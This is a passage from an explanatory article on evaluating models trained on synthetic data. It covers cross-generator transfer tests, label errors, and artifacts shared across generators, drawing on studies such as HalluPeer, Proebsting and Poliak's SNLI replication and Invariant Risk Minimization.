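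Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, studied this with text that models generated without a prompt. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on about 5 million tokens from each of four sources and measured how its scores changed on general tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The model gained most from its own text, followed by text from a larger Qwen2.5 model, then text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model trained with a different recipe. Text from a Llama model helped least and often lowered scores.

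Alemohammad and colleagues also ran the reverse test, with a Llama student, because Qwen's text might simply have been better. On the tests where the Llama student improved at all, Qwen's text did not beat Llama's own, and on two of them it did worse. The usefulness of a set of text therefore seems to depend on which model is learning from it. At one sampling setting, the Qwen student predicted its own text and Llama's almost equally well on average, but only its own text improved its reasoning. The study did not measure the mechanism, and its text had no labels, so the effect on a student learning to judge cases could be smaller or larger.

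If the student in the clinic's matrix is related to A and learns better from A's cases, both scores in A's row rise by a similar amount. The formula counts this rise as training-set quality, so the gap stays about the same. The higher row doesn't show that A's cases are better for every student. The relationship would distort the gap itself if it made the student especially quick to learn patterns peculiar to A's cases. The developer can check for this by rerunning the matrix with a student from a different family. Aperstein and Apartsin avoided most of this problem by using BERT, an older and much smaller model unrelated to gpt-5-nano.

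### Wrong labels in one generator's cases

A generator prompted for an urgent case sometimes writes a routine one, which makes its label wrong. If these errors are random, they distort the plain drops much more than the gap. For example, if a random 10% of the labels in B's test set are wrong, the score of 78 becomes 72.4 and the score of 80 becomes 74. The drop from A to B grows from 12 points to 17.6, which looks like much worse transfer, but the gap only shrinks from 4 to 3.8.

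Label errors can have large effects on real data. When Aperstein and Apartsin rescored a trained model using only the test reviews whose labels the auditor had fully confirmed, its F1 rose from 0.276 to 0.307. Errors in the training reviews mattered more. Aperstein and Apartsin divided the collection into quarters by the auditor's score and trained a model on the same number of reviews from each. On the nine aspects they tested, F1 was 0.285 for the model trained on the worst quarter and 0.411 for the one trained on the best, although a single generator had written both quarters. Two generators with different error rates could easily show a gap of that size even if their writing habits were the same.

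An automated checker can favour one model family, particularly its own. Aperstein and Apartsin tested for this by altering human-labelled reviews so that some labels were false, then asking a GPT model and a Gemini model to find the false ones. Gemini agreed with the human labels slightly more than GPT (a kappa of 0.62 against 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This is some reassurance about using a GPT model to check GPT's reviews, though neither checker was accurate enough to replace people.

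Consistent errors are more serious than random ones. Suppose B always treats sudden loss of vision as routine. A model trained on B learns this mistake, and B's test set scores it as correct. The model trained on A answers the same cases correctly and is marked wrong. The formula includes both effects in the own-generator bonus, so a difference in medical judgment looks like a difference in writing habits. To tell them apart, doctors who do not know the intended labels can relabel a sample of each test set, and the developer can recalculate the gap with their answers. If most of the gap disappears, B's labels need correcting before its writing style is examined.

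## What have these tests found in tasks that need expert judgment?

Few examples have been published, and the fullest comes from peer review. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained models to find false claims in reviews of scientific papers, then tested them on claims planted by a different language model. The scores hardly changed, but the test varied very little else, which limits what the result proves.

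### How the false claims get into the reviews

A claim counts as false here if the reviewed paper contradicts or does not support it. Harsh opinions don't count. Checking a claim takes some expertise, because it may concern a number in an appendix or a comparison the paper makes only in passing.

Lin and colleagues took about 38,000 human reviews of 12,000 papers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and had a model alter individual sentences rather than write whole reviews. The alterations follow a taxonomy of errors arranged as a tree of 265 nodes. Under the root are nine broad categories, such as wrong numbers, swapped names and exaggeration, which divide into 55 narrower types and then into 200 very specific ones. For example, "Number" contains "Year Discrepancy", which contains "Citation Year Substitution". Each node at the end of a branch has an instruction for producing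 that error.

Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, does most of the work:

1. It compares each review with the meta-review, which sums up all the reviews of a paper, and keeps reviews whose main points the meta-review adopted. This is meant to exclude human reviews that already contain errors.
2. It checks which errors could fit a given sentence. A sentence without a number cannot receive a wrong one.
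3. It rewrites the sentence according to the instruction.
4. It compares the two versions and discards the new one if the meaning is the same.

No step checks the altered sentence against the paper. The rewrite prompt contains only the instruction and the sentence, and the last step checks only whether the meaning changed. If Qwen turned "strong results" into "outstanding results", the sentence would count as false even if the results were outstanding. The label therefore means only that a model changed the sentence's meaning.

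The dataset supports three tasks. In detection, a model decides whether a review or a single sentence contains a planted error. In classification, it assigns an altered sentence to one of the nine broad categories. In localisation, it marks the false words.

On whole reviews from NeurIPS 2024, fine-tuned models detected planted errors much better than GPT-5.2 did with only a prompt. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B reached an F1 of 0.90 and a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters reached 0.84, compared with 0.68 for GPT-5.2. The fine-tuned models may have learned to check technical claims, or they may have learned to recognize Qwen's alterations.

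### Swapping the model that plants the errors

Lin and colleagues built further test sets in which Mistral-Small-3.1 or Llama 3.3 70B made and verified the alterations. They tested the same detector, the Qwen3-32B they had trained on Qwen's alterations. The table gives the detector's F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

| Task | Reviews from | Qwen's errors | Mistral's errors | Llama's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
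| Detection, whole reviews | NeurIPS | 89.8 | 87.8 | 91.7 |
| | ICLR | 89.1 | 87.9 | 89.2 |
| Detection, sentences | NeurIPS | 91.1 | 90.1 | 92.5 |
| | ICLR | 93.6 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| Classification, sentences | NeurIPS | 82.4 | 79.2 | 76.5 |
| | ICLR | 85.3 | 84.8 | 83.7 |
| Localisation, by word | NeurIPS | 90.6 | 88.8 | 89.2 |
| | ICLR | 92.8 | 92.3 | 94.8 |

Lin and colleagues report that detection F1 shifted by 0.01 to 0.02 on average. Classification scores generally stayed within 0.05 and localisation scores within 0.02. They conclude that the detector recognises errors of meaning and does not rely only on stylistic tics.

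The F1 scores slightly understate the changes in detection. People wrote the clean reviews in every test set, so a new generator mainly affects the share of altered reviews that the detector finds. On NeurIPS reviews, the detector found 84.6% of those altered by Qwen, 81.2% of those altered by Mistral and 87.7% of those altered by Llama. The largest fall was a modest 4.4 points, on ICLR reviews altered by Mistral.

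Classification scores changed more. When the model classified errors from whole reviews, some scores rose and others fell, by up to 6.6 points. For single sentences, scores fell in all eight comparisons (two generators, two conferences and two ways of averaging F1), by up to 5.9 points. The detector may have learned a little about how Qwen carries out each instruction. Llama may also follow the instructions less exactly, which would make some of its labels wrong.

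Nobody trained a detector on Mistral's or Llama's alterations, so the transfer gap can't be calculated. There could be a gap even where scores rose. If Llama's errors were 5 points easier to spot, a detector with a 3-point advantage on errors from the generator it was trained on would still score 2 points higher on Llama's, which is about the increase seen on whole NeurIPS reviews.

The detector and the training generator were also the same model. Lin and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen models as well, but ran the swap only with Qwen3-32B. A detector from another model family might have transferred better or worse.

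### What the swap left unchanged

Because the human reviews, the taxonomy and the construction procedure stayed fixed, the results support only the narrow claim that the detector does not depend heavily on phrasing peculiar to Qwen. Such phrasing was unlikely to be common anyway, since a prompt that asks for one change to one given sentence leaves little room for variation. Modarres and colleagues found authorship hardest to identify when the task was to rewrite a given text.

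Lin and colleagues also used the three generators to build the taxonomy. Qwen, Llama and Mistral each drafted a tree of errors, and a node from Qwen's tree was kept only if at least one of the other trees contained a close match. People then reviewed the overlapping nodes. This is a sensible way to remove one model's odd ideas about peer review, but it also meant that errors only Qwen would have proposed were removed before the test began. Separate taxonomies from separate teams would have made the test harder.

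A bigger problem is that only the altered sentences come from a language model. The detector could raise its score by picking out the machine-written sentence in a human review, without using the paper. That cue would be present whichever model altered the sentences.

Detectors of machine-written text show that this kind of cue can transfer. In *LLMTrace* (2025), removing a developer's whole model family from the training data lowered a detector's F1 on that family's text by less than 1.5%, for each of the three families left out. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) describes detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers and tested on five other models. One, based on RoBERTa, separated human from machine text almost perfectly on all five, with an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993. Another, based on DeBERTa, fell to between 0.499 and 0.607, close to guessing, when the questions came from a different collection.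 This happened whichever model had written the answers, so changing only the generator would not have revealed the weakness.

These experiments used longer texts, and a single altered sentence gives a detector less evidence. How much the cue helped in *HalluPeer* is unknown. The pipeline's last step discards rewrites that keep the original meaning, and these could serve as a control. Adding them to the clean examples would put machine-written sentences under both labels.

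The instructions could also leave recognisable patterns. Exaggerating a claim tends to add strong words, so a detector might learn to flag strong words. Lin and colleagues cut training examples at 4,096 tokens, which is shorter than most conference papers, so the detector probably learned to judge many claims from only part of the paper. Detection F1 stayed between 0.86 and 0.93 when they trained on one conference and tested on the other, but Qwen had planted the errors in both, so this result doesn't rule out that the detector relied on such patterns.

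### Real errors in real reviews

Lin and colleagues also tested the detector on errors that reviewers had made themselves. Two expert annotators compared 1,161 NeurIPS 2024 reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found false claims in 20 of them, or 1.7%. The detector, this time trained on altered ICLR reviews, flagged all 20. It also flagged 252 of the other 1,141 reviews, a false-positive rate of 22.1%.

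Since these counts refer to whole reviews, its precision is

20 / (20 + 252) = 7.4%.

Anyone following up the detector's warnings would read almost fourteen reviews for each one with a real error. In a separate check with a similar result, Lin and colleagues ran a detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews, inspected 200 consecutive flagged instances, and confirmed 11 (5.5%) as errors. One reviewer had written that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2. Some of the false alarms came from reviewers quoting a paper's own exaggerated claims, as you would expect if the detector reacts to how a claim sounds.

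The detector's precision was low on real reviews mostly because few of them contain errors. In the synthetic test, half of the reviews contained one. Even if the detector had missed errors and raised false alarms at the same rates on real reviews, its precision would have been only about 10%.

The detector found all 20 errors, which is evidence that it does more than recognise machine-written text. A detector that could only do that would flag reviews with human errors about as often as other human reviews, so it would catch four or five of the 20. With only 20 cases, though, the result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 83%. The detector may also have flagged some of these reviews because of a sentence that did not contain the error.

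The more important comparison is with Qwen3-32B before training, which found 19 of the 20. The table compares this version and the trained one on NeurIPS reviews. The false-alarm rates for planted errors follow from the published precision and recall, given that half of those reviews were clean.

| Qwen3-32B | Planted errors found | False alarms | Real errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
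| prompted only | 61% | 36% | 95% | 29.5% |
| trained on altered ICLR reviews | 85% | 13% | 100% | 22.1% |

On planted errors, training improved the detection and false alarm rates by more than 20 points each. On real errors, the trained model detected one more flawed review, and its false alarm rate fell by about 7 points. Detection had little room to improve from 95%, but false alarms could have fallen much further. About two-thirds of the reduction in false alarms did not carry over, even though people wrote the clean reviews in both tests. One known difference is that the clean reviews in the synthetic test had passed the comparison with meta-reviews. Whatever the cause, changing the model that inserted the errors did not reveal this shortfall.

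Given only a prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20 real errors and raised 3 false alarms, a precision of 85%. Lin and colleagues suggest using their detector as a first screen and having a person or a stronger model make the final decision. That makes sense if missed errors have serious consequences and the stronger model is too expensive to run on every review.

### Medicine

None of the thirteen case studies in the survey by Apartsin and Aperstein reports a cross-generator test. Each study used one model family to write its synthetic text, with OpenAI's models used in ten studies and Llama, Qwen and Gemma in one each. Other work does swap generators. *RoSE* (2025) trains a classifier on one generator's texts and tests it on all the others' to choose a generator. The course-review benchmark also swaps generators and shows an unexplained drop on Gemini's reviews.

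Using different generators for training and testing would be especially useful for one of the survey's triage studies. GPT-4o wrote 3,000 patient histories, some deliberately misleading, for a model that sorts portal messages by clinical risk. A standard clinical language model reached 82.8% accuracy. With an added safety layer trained on misleading cases, it reached 99.7% and caught every emergency. GPT-4o wrote the misleading cases for both training and testing, so the layer may have learned to recognise either emergencies or GPT-4o's way of disguising them.

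Another study in the survey changed the style of the cases while keeping the diagnosis. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote 1,200 clean symptom descriptions with repetition, digressions and personal stories. BERT's accuracy fell from 98.3% on the clean descriptions to 79.2% on the noisiest ones, and FLAN-T5's fell from 97.1% to 87.1%. Both drops are far larger than any difference in the *HalluPeer* swap. But rambling descriptions are also harder to diagnose from, and because only one model did the rewriting, the experiment cannot show how much of each drop came from that difficulty and how much from reliance on wording.

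The one study with an authentic test set used synthetic text only to supplement real data. Two reviewers labelled 5,000 real questions about medication, and GPT-4.1 wrote extra examples of the rare dangerous ones. Adding these examples raised GPT-4.1's own F1 on real questions from 0.78 to 0.85. This supports adding synthetic examples to a real dataset, but a model trained entirely on synthetic cases could do much worse.

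Other medical work validates synthetic cases without training models on them. *Syn-STARTS* (2025) generated cases for sorting casualties by urgency and compared them with cases written by experts. Three clinical experts could not tell the two kinds apart, and models' accuracies on the two kinds were strongly correlated (r = 0.92). This supports using the synthetic cases to rank existing models, but it provides little evidence of what a model would learn from them.

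Planted errors also appear in medical benchmarks. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) covers fifteen models and four datasets of paired clinical notes. The notes in each pair differ by one sentence, and only one note contains the error. The models could locate the relevant evidence but had trouble judging it, a weakness that standard scoring had partly hidden. The study prompted the models rather than training them on one generator's cases, so it did not test transfer to another generator.

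### Software security

In security, *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used a pipeline much like *HalluPeer*'s. Qwen2.5-32B read ordinary code files from GitHub, chose which of 25 common weaknesses each file could plausibly contain, and rewrote the code to include one, three, five or nine of them. Five models then had to list the weaknesses. Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the planted weaknesses in C files with one weakness, but only 46% in those with nine.

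Pushkar and colleagues acknowledge that inserting a flaw may create an artifact, such as a sudden change of style, that a model could use to find it. They did not test for this, and one of their results makes it more worrying. In nearly every setting, at least 97% of the weaknesses that a model reported were ones that Qwen had planted. The code came from GitHub and presumably had flaws of its own. Reporting those would have counted as a mistake, but the models almost never did. This could be because the planted flaws stood out from the surrounding code, or because of a quirk in the scoring.

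Qwen2.5-32B wrote the flaws but had no visible advantage in finding them. It found 70% of the single flaws in C files, while the other four models found between 90% and 95%. But all five models were only prompted, so this result doesn't show how well a detector trained on Qwen's insertions would perform.

Detectors trained on real code have had a similar problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites work by Risse and Böhme, who found that leading detectors relied on features unrelated to the flaw and could not distinguish vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. A detector trained on planted flaws could fail in the same way. To test such a detector, a developer could have Llama or Mistral plant the same weaknesses in the same files, then repeat the training with those versions. Each generator should also rewrite some files without adding a flaw, so that a change of style does not reveal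 which files are flawed.

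## Why can a model pass by using artifacts that all generators share?

A cross-generator test only compares generators with one another. If a feature predicts the label equally well in every generator's cases, a model that relies on it scores the same on all of them. A model that relies on an expert's reasons can also do this, so the transfer matrix cannot distinguish the two. That requires cases where the feature no longer predicts the label, which none of these generators produces.

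Writing more cases with the same generators does not expose a shared artifact. Neither does training on generator B's cases and testing on A's, because the model learns the same artifact and does just as well. Adding generators helps only if at least one of them does not produce the artifact. Suppose 80% of model families produce it and the tester picks five families at random. The chance that all five produce it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The real chance is probably higher, because some families train on others' outputs.

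### Three models for the invented clinic

Suppose every generator ends 85% of its routine summaries with a reassuring sentence, but only 5% of its urgent ones. Real doctors write such a sentence in 20% of both. A rule that labels a summary urgent when the sentence is missing gets 95% of the generators' urgent summaries and 85% of their routine ones right, an average of 90%. On the doctors' summaries, it gets 80% of the urgent ones and 20% of the routine ones right, an average of 50%, which is no better than chance.

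The clinic's developer has three candidate models, all trained on generator A's cases. One relies on a phrase that only A overuses, one on the reassuring sentence and one on the symptoms. Their accuracies, in percent, are:

| What the model relies on | A's cases | B's cases | Human cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's phrase | 95 | 50 | 50 |
| the reassuring sentence | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| the symptoms | 70 | 70 | 70 |

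The phrase model would score highest on a held-out test of A's cases. The cross-generator test rightly eliminates it, because its accuracy falls by 45 points on B's cases. The developer would then choose the sentence model, because its accuracy does not fall on B's cases and is 20 points higher than the symptom model's on both sets. In the clinic, the sentence model would do no better than chance, while the rejected symptom model would be right 70% of the time.

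Training on B's cases instead would not change the choice, because the sentence model would also score 90 on both sets and have a transfer gap of zero.

A model that learns the symptoms as well as the sentence is not necessarily safe. Suppose each clue simply points to "urgent" or "routine", and their errors are independent. When the clues disagree, the sentence is right more often in the training cases, so the most accurate rule always follows the sentence. A model using this rule also scores 90, 90 and 50. Real symptoms vary in strength, and a very alarming one could outweigh a reassuring ending, so a real model would probably score between 50% and 70% in the clinic.

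The artifact doesn't even have to be equally strong in every generator's cases. Suppose B writes the reassuring sentence in only 65% of its routine summaries. The rule's accuracy on B's cases drops to 80%, whichever generator it was learned from. Using the formula for two generators, the transfer gap is

(90 + 80 − 80 − 90) / 2 = 0.

The formula treats the 10-point difference as a difference in test difficulty. Testers usually want this, but here it hides a sign that the model is relying on a habit.

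### What invariance can and cannot guarantee

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) studied a similar problem in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, for models trained on several datasets at once. Their example is a classifier trained on photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures, so the classifier can learn to label any green landscape a cow and then fail on a cow at the beach. The proportion of cows on grass might be 80% in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, but cows have the same shape in both. Their method therefore looks for features that have the same relationship to the label in every dataset.

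They call each dataset an *environment*. Let Φ be the part of a model that turns a case X into features, and let Y be the label. For common ways of measuring error, the features allow an *invariant predictor* if

E[Y | Φ(X) = h]

is the same in every environment, for each value h that occurs in all of them. In the clinic, this means that if the model sees two groups of summaries as alike, the share of urgent ones must be the same whichever generator wrote them.

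This condition is stricter than a transfer gap of zero. In the example where B uses the reassuring sentence less often, 86% of A's summaries without the sentence are urgent, compared with 73% of B's, so the sentence fails the condition even though the gap is zero. To apply the same idea without a special training method, a tester can take the cases a model rates as about 80% likely to be urgent and check what share really are urgent in each generator's set. A difference is a reason to investigate, although wrong labels could also cause one.

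Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated the method on images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. They also coloured each image red or green. Colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set.

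| Training method | Accuracy on training sets | Accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

If the two training sets had come from two different generators, a cross-generator test would not have exposed the colour rule. The rule scores 80% on one set and 90% on the other, whichever set a model learned it from, so its transfer gap is zero. The new method detected the rule because colour predicted the label better in one set than in the other. If colour had matched the label in 85% of cases in both sets, it would have met the condition for invariance, and nothing in the method would have ruled it out.

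The guarantee therefore depends on assumptions about the environments:

- The relationship between the real evidence and the label must be the same everywhere, including in the clinic.
- The environments must have different biases. Arjovsky and colleagues state this condition in their summary of the method, and shared artifacts violate it.
- There must be enough environments. Their theorem covers linear models and requires more than d − r + d/r of them, where d is the number of input features and r is the number of independent combinations that the model keeps. With 100 features and 10 combinations, that is more than 100 generators.

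Arjovsky and colleagues call this number pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. But they designed those environments to differ in the misleading feature. They also could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear models, which include every language model. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of the method can miss the right features even on very simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training. So using this method to train on cases from several generators would not be a dependable fix, even if the generators' artifacts differed.

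Labels by construction cause a further difficulty. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, under their assumptions, a predictor that is invariant across all possible environments uses only the direct causes of the label. This fits a doctor who reads a summary and then decides, because the summary's content leads to the judgment. In a synthetic case, the label comes first and both the chest pain and the reassuring sentence are effects of it, so the causal argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

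### A classifier that cannot do the task

An experiment with natural language inference shows how well artifacts can transfer between real generators. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) recreated part of SNLI, a dataset that crowd workers wrote from photo captions. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B the workers' instructions and a third of the training captions. For each caption, each model wrote one sentence that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false, which produced about 134,000 training pairs per model. Proebsting and Poliak excluded a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels in a sample.

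They then ran a partial-input test, training BERT classifiers on the new sentences without the captions. Guessing gives 33% accuracy. The percentages below are accuracies from Proebsting and Poliak's 2024 paper on the same data.

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | on Llama-2 | on Mistral | on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (people) | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
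| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The classifiers trained on model-written sentences average 91% on their own generator's sentences, 73.5% on another model's and 58% on SNLI. A cross-generator test would detect the 17.5-point drop among the three language models. But the classifiers still beat guessing by about 40 points when another model writes the test, compared with 58 points on their own generator's sentences. A tester who took the remaining score as a measure of judgment would give substantial credit to classifiers that never saw half of each problem.

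Wrong labels probably don't explain these results. In samples of 300 pairs, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 90% of Llama-2's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% of SNLI's.

Proebsting and Poliak suggest that the language models may have similar biases, because classifiers trained on one model's sentences do much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI. The gap varies by generator. The Mistral classifier scores 77% on Llama-2's sentences and 51% on SNLI, but the GPT-4 classifier scores 68% on Mistral's sentences and 65% on SNLI.

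The comparison also doesn't account for differences in difficulty. The classifier trained on SNLI averages 74% on the three models' sentences, slightly above the 73.5% for classifiers trained on a different model's sentences. Training on another model's sentences is better by 4 or 5 points when testing on Llama-2's and Mistral's, but worse by almost 12 when testing on GPT-4's. So the low scores on SNLI mostly reflect weaker or more varied artifacts in SNLI, which is plausible because many people wrote it. The matrix is strong evidence of artifacts that all four sources share, but weaker evidence of artifacts that only language models share.

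### The words that give the answer away

A few words account for much of what transfers. In Proebsting and Poliak's tests, a simple word-counting classifier that used only the ten most informative words from a language model's generated training set was right more than 60% of the time on that model's test sentences. The same kind of classifier barely beat guessing with ten words from SNLI. They also tried fifty words per dataset, and a classifier using the words from one language model still beat guessing on sentences from the others.

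The table shows how often a sentence containing each word had the given label. A dash means the word was not among the ten most frequent giveaways for that label in that dataset.

| Word | Label | SNLI | Llama-2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outdoors | must be true | – | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| activity | must be true | 0.83 | 0.83 | – | 0.97 |
| practicing | might be true | – | 0.86 | – | 0.87 |
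| friends | might be true | – | – | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| sleeping | must be false | 0.84 | 0.82 | – | 0.91 |
| celebrity | must be false | – | 0.92 | – | – |
| bench | must be false | – | – | 0.87 | – |
| swimming | must be false | – | – | – | 0.92 |

Some of these words are specific to one generator. For example, GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its false sentences, over a fifth of the total. This may be partly because SNLI's workers were advised not to reuse the same sentence, while GPT-4 received each caption in a separate request that didn't include its earlier sentences.

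Different generators often use the same method even when their words differ. To write a false sentence about people hiking, GPT-4 put them in a pool and an SNLI worker put them in a living room. Both replaced the caption's activity or place with an incompatible one. A classifier that learned this general pattern could transfer better than one that had only memorised "swimming".

Artifacts can be surface features such as length, not only particular words. *Judging by the Cover (2026)* describes predicting labels in existing datasets from only six surface features. The AUROC was 0.973 on HaluEval QA, which tests whether models recognise made-up answers, largely because of a difference in word count. It was 0.641 on MultiNLI and at least 0.578 on SNLI. Length could easily become an artifact that all generators share, as with the clinic's full histories and short notes.

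A model given the full problem may not rely on such clues. Proebsting and Poliak cite Srikanth and Rudinger, who found that inference models could do well without the premise but in practice still used it. The 2025 experiment shows that the clues were available to a model and transferred between generators, but it did not measure how much a model given the captions would use them.

### Where the shared clues came from

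One possible source of shared artifacts is the prompt. All three language models saw the same worked example, in which the caption was "Two dogs are running through a field." The sample answers said that there were animals outdoors, that some puppies were running to catch a stick, and that the pets were sitting on a couch. Several of these words predicted the label in the generated data. "Outdoors" predicted a true sentence in all three models' data, "catch" predicted a possible one in Llama-2's, and "sitting" and "couch" predicted a false one in Mistral's.

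Copying from the prompt cannot fully explain the shared give-aways. Proebsting and Poliak list the ten most frequent give-away words for each label and model. Only 10 of those 90 entries appear in the prompt, though some of those 10 are very common. "Friends", "practicing", "activity" and "sleeping" are not in the prompt, yet each is a give-away for at least two models. Because every generator used the same prompt, the experiment cannot measure how much the prompt contributed to the transfer.

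Habits that come from the prompt are still shared artifacts. Suppose the clinic's prompt illustrates an urgent case with a patient who collapsed at work. Every generator might then write too many workplace collapses, and a model that learned to rely on them would do well on every generator's cases.

The language models may also have picked up artifacts from SNLI, if they saw it during pretraining. Proebsting and Poliak looked for copying by comparing each model's sentence with the SNLI sentence for the same caption and label. On a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same set of words), the average overlap was between 0.19 and 0.22. They also read thousands of examples and found that the models' sentences generally differed from SNLI's in meaning as well as wording.

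This makes large-scale copying unlikely. But a model could learn from SNLI that false captions often mention sleeping, even without memorizing any particular caption. The best check would be to use a generator whose training data is public and does not include SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak tried three models with open training data, but none wrote true sentences accurately enough to be usable.

The most convincing explanation is that people and language models use similar shortcuts when they write a sentence for a given label. The SNLI classifier scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences, 16 points higher than on SNLI. The models generalised and negated much as the crowd workers had, and both added unstated details to write sentences that might be true.

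*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling (2025)* describes the same shortcuts in human-written data and attributes the frequent negations to how easy it is to negate a premise. Phrases such as "going to" and "practicing for" predicted the neutral label because they add an intention the premise does not mention. "Going" and "practicing" also give away the label in the language models' sentences.

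The same problem can arise when a developer uses human-written cases for a final check. If the developer asks doctors to write fifty urgent summaries and fifty routine ones, the doctors may take the same shortcuts as the generators, such as making every urgent patient a textbook example. A model that relied on this artifact could then pass a test written entirely by people, so the final check should use natural cases rather than ones written for the test.

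### Evidence from newer generators

GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B all date from 2023, and newer models may write with fewer or different shortcuts. The closest recent counterpart is *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026), which separated the effect of the prompt from the effect of having a language model write the text. Its experiment concerned searching for duplicate mathematics problems rather than classification.

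Habibullah and colleagues studied MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark in which a search model must find an equivalent rewrite of a given problem among 117,088 documents. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the correct documents from a fixed prompt, along with near-misses that change the problem slightly. The researchers trained copies of a small search model on different sets of 6,145 examples, each containing a problem, an equivalent rewrite and usually some near-misses. For one set, Qwen3-32B wrote the rewrites and near-misses using the benchmark's published prompt. For another, algebra software produced both without a language model. A third set combined Qwen's rewrites from an unrelated prompt with the software's near-misses.

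They also tested the search models on real duplicates, where different countries had printed the same competition problem in different languages. The table gives the percentage of searches that ranked the correct document first. The benchmark scores are for the easy level.

| Source of the training rewrites | Benchmark | Real duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| no additional training | 8.3 | 84.7 |
| algebra software | 17.1 | 56.5 |
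| Qwen, unrelated prompt | 46.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen, benchmark's prompt | 62.4 | 66.3 |

The model trained on text Qwen wrote from the benchmark's prompt scored 45 points higher on the benchmark than the model trained on the software's examples, even though Gemini had written the benchmark. On real duplicates the lead shrank to 10 points. As in the clinic, the ranking of the two Qwen-trained models also reversed, with the one trained with the benchmark's prompt scoring 15 points higher than the other on the benchmark but 12 points lower on real duplicates. Using Qwen instead of Gemini to write the training text had therefore not removed the advantage of training on text made in the same way as the test.

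The unrelated prompt recovered 30 points of that 45-point advantage, and another unrelated prompt recovered 22. Habibullah and colleagues also paraphrased problems by machine-translating them into another language and back, which recovered less than 2 points. They conclude that half to two-thirds of the advantage came from having a language model write the training text, and the other 15 to 25 points from the shared prompt. However, translation changes a text less than Qwen's rewriting does, so deeper paraphrasing could still account for part of the effect they attribute to the language model.

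The comparison with real duplicates also has a weakness, because all the additional training was in English and may have made the models worse at matching problems across languages. A second test used 125 problems reprinted in the same language. Neither Qwen-trained model had a measurable lead over the one trained on the software's examples, but the test was too small to detect differences of less than about 12 points.

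In the same experiment, varying the prompt removed more of the artifact than regenerating the text alone, but most of the lead remained. When Habibullah and colleagues regenerated the benchmark's correct documents with the original prompt, the lead fell by less than a quarter. When they used several prompts, it fell by less than two-fifths.

Success on another generator's text can also come from learning the real task. Habibullah and colleagues ran a similar experiment on MELD, a set of 270 pairs of equivalent mathematical statements that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and people edited. MELD's prompt was unpublished, so they reconstructed the procedure from a description and had Qwen write training pairs. The trained model found the correct statement 27 percentage points more often than the untrained one. It also improved on the real duplicates in different languages, from 84.7% to 90.7%, and did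 about as well as before on those in the same language. On both benchmarks, training on Qwen's text greatly raised scores on another family's text, so only testing on human-written duplicates could show which model had improved at finding real ones.

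## How alike are the cases that different model families write, and why?

A good transfer score means less when the generators share more habits. Researchers have measured how alike language models write, mostly in answers to ordinary chat requests, and disagree about how strong the similarity is.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) had more than 70 language models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description. Each model answered each request 50 times. They compared answers by turning each into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures roughly what a text is about. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same content and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

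Among the 25 models that Jiang and colleagues describe in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The average for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o was 0.81, and their descriptions of a range of iPhone cases shared some phrases word for word. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, about 8 different models had written them. If each model's answers had been distinct from the others', a single model would have written all 50.

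The only point of comparison was pairs of answers to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. That baseline is easy to exceed, because any two descriptions of iPhone cases will be more alike than a description of iPhone cases and a poem about the sea, whoever wrote them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated a higher baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them. They compared pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as a metaphor that likens time to a river and one that likens it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.72 when they identified such pairs by clustering the embeddings, and 0.70 when they had a language model label each answer's main idea. So two answers can score 0.7 just because they respond to the same request, and the lower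 end of the range of similarities between models is hardly above that.

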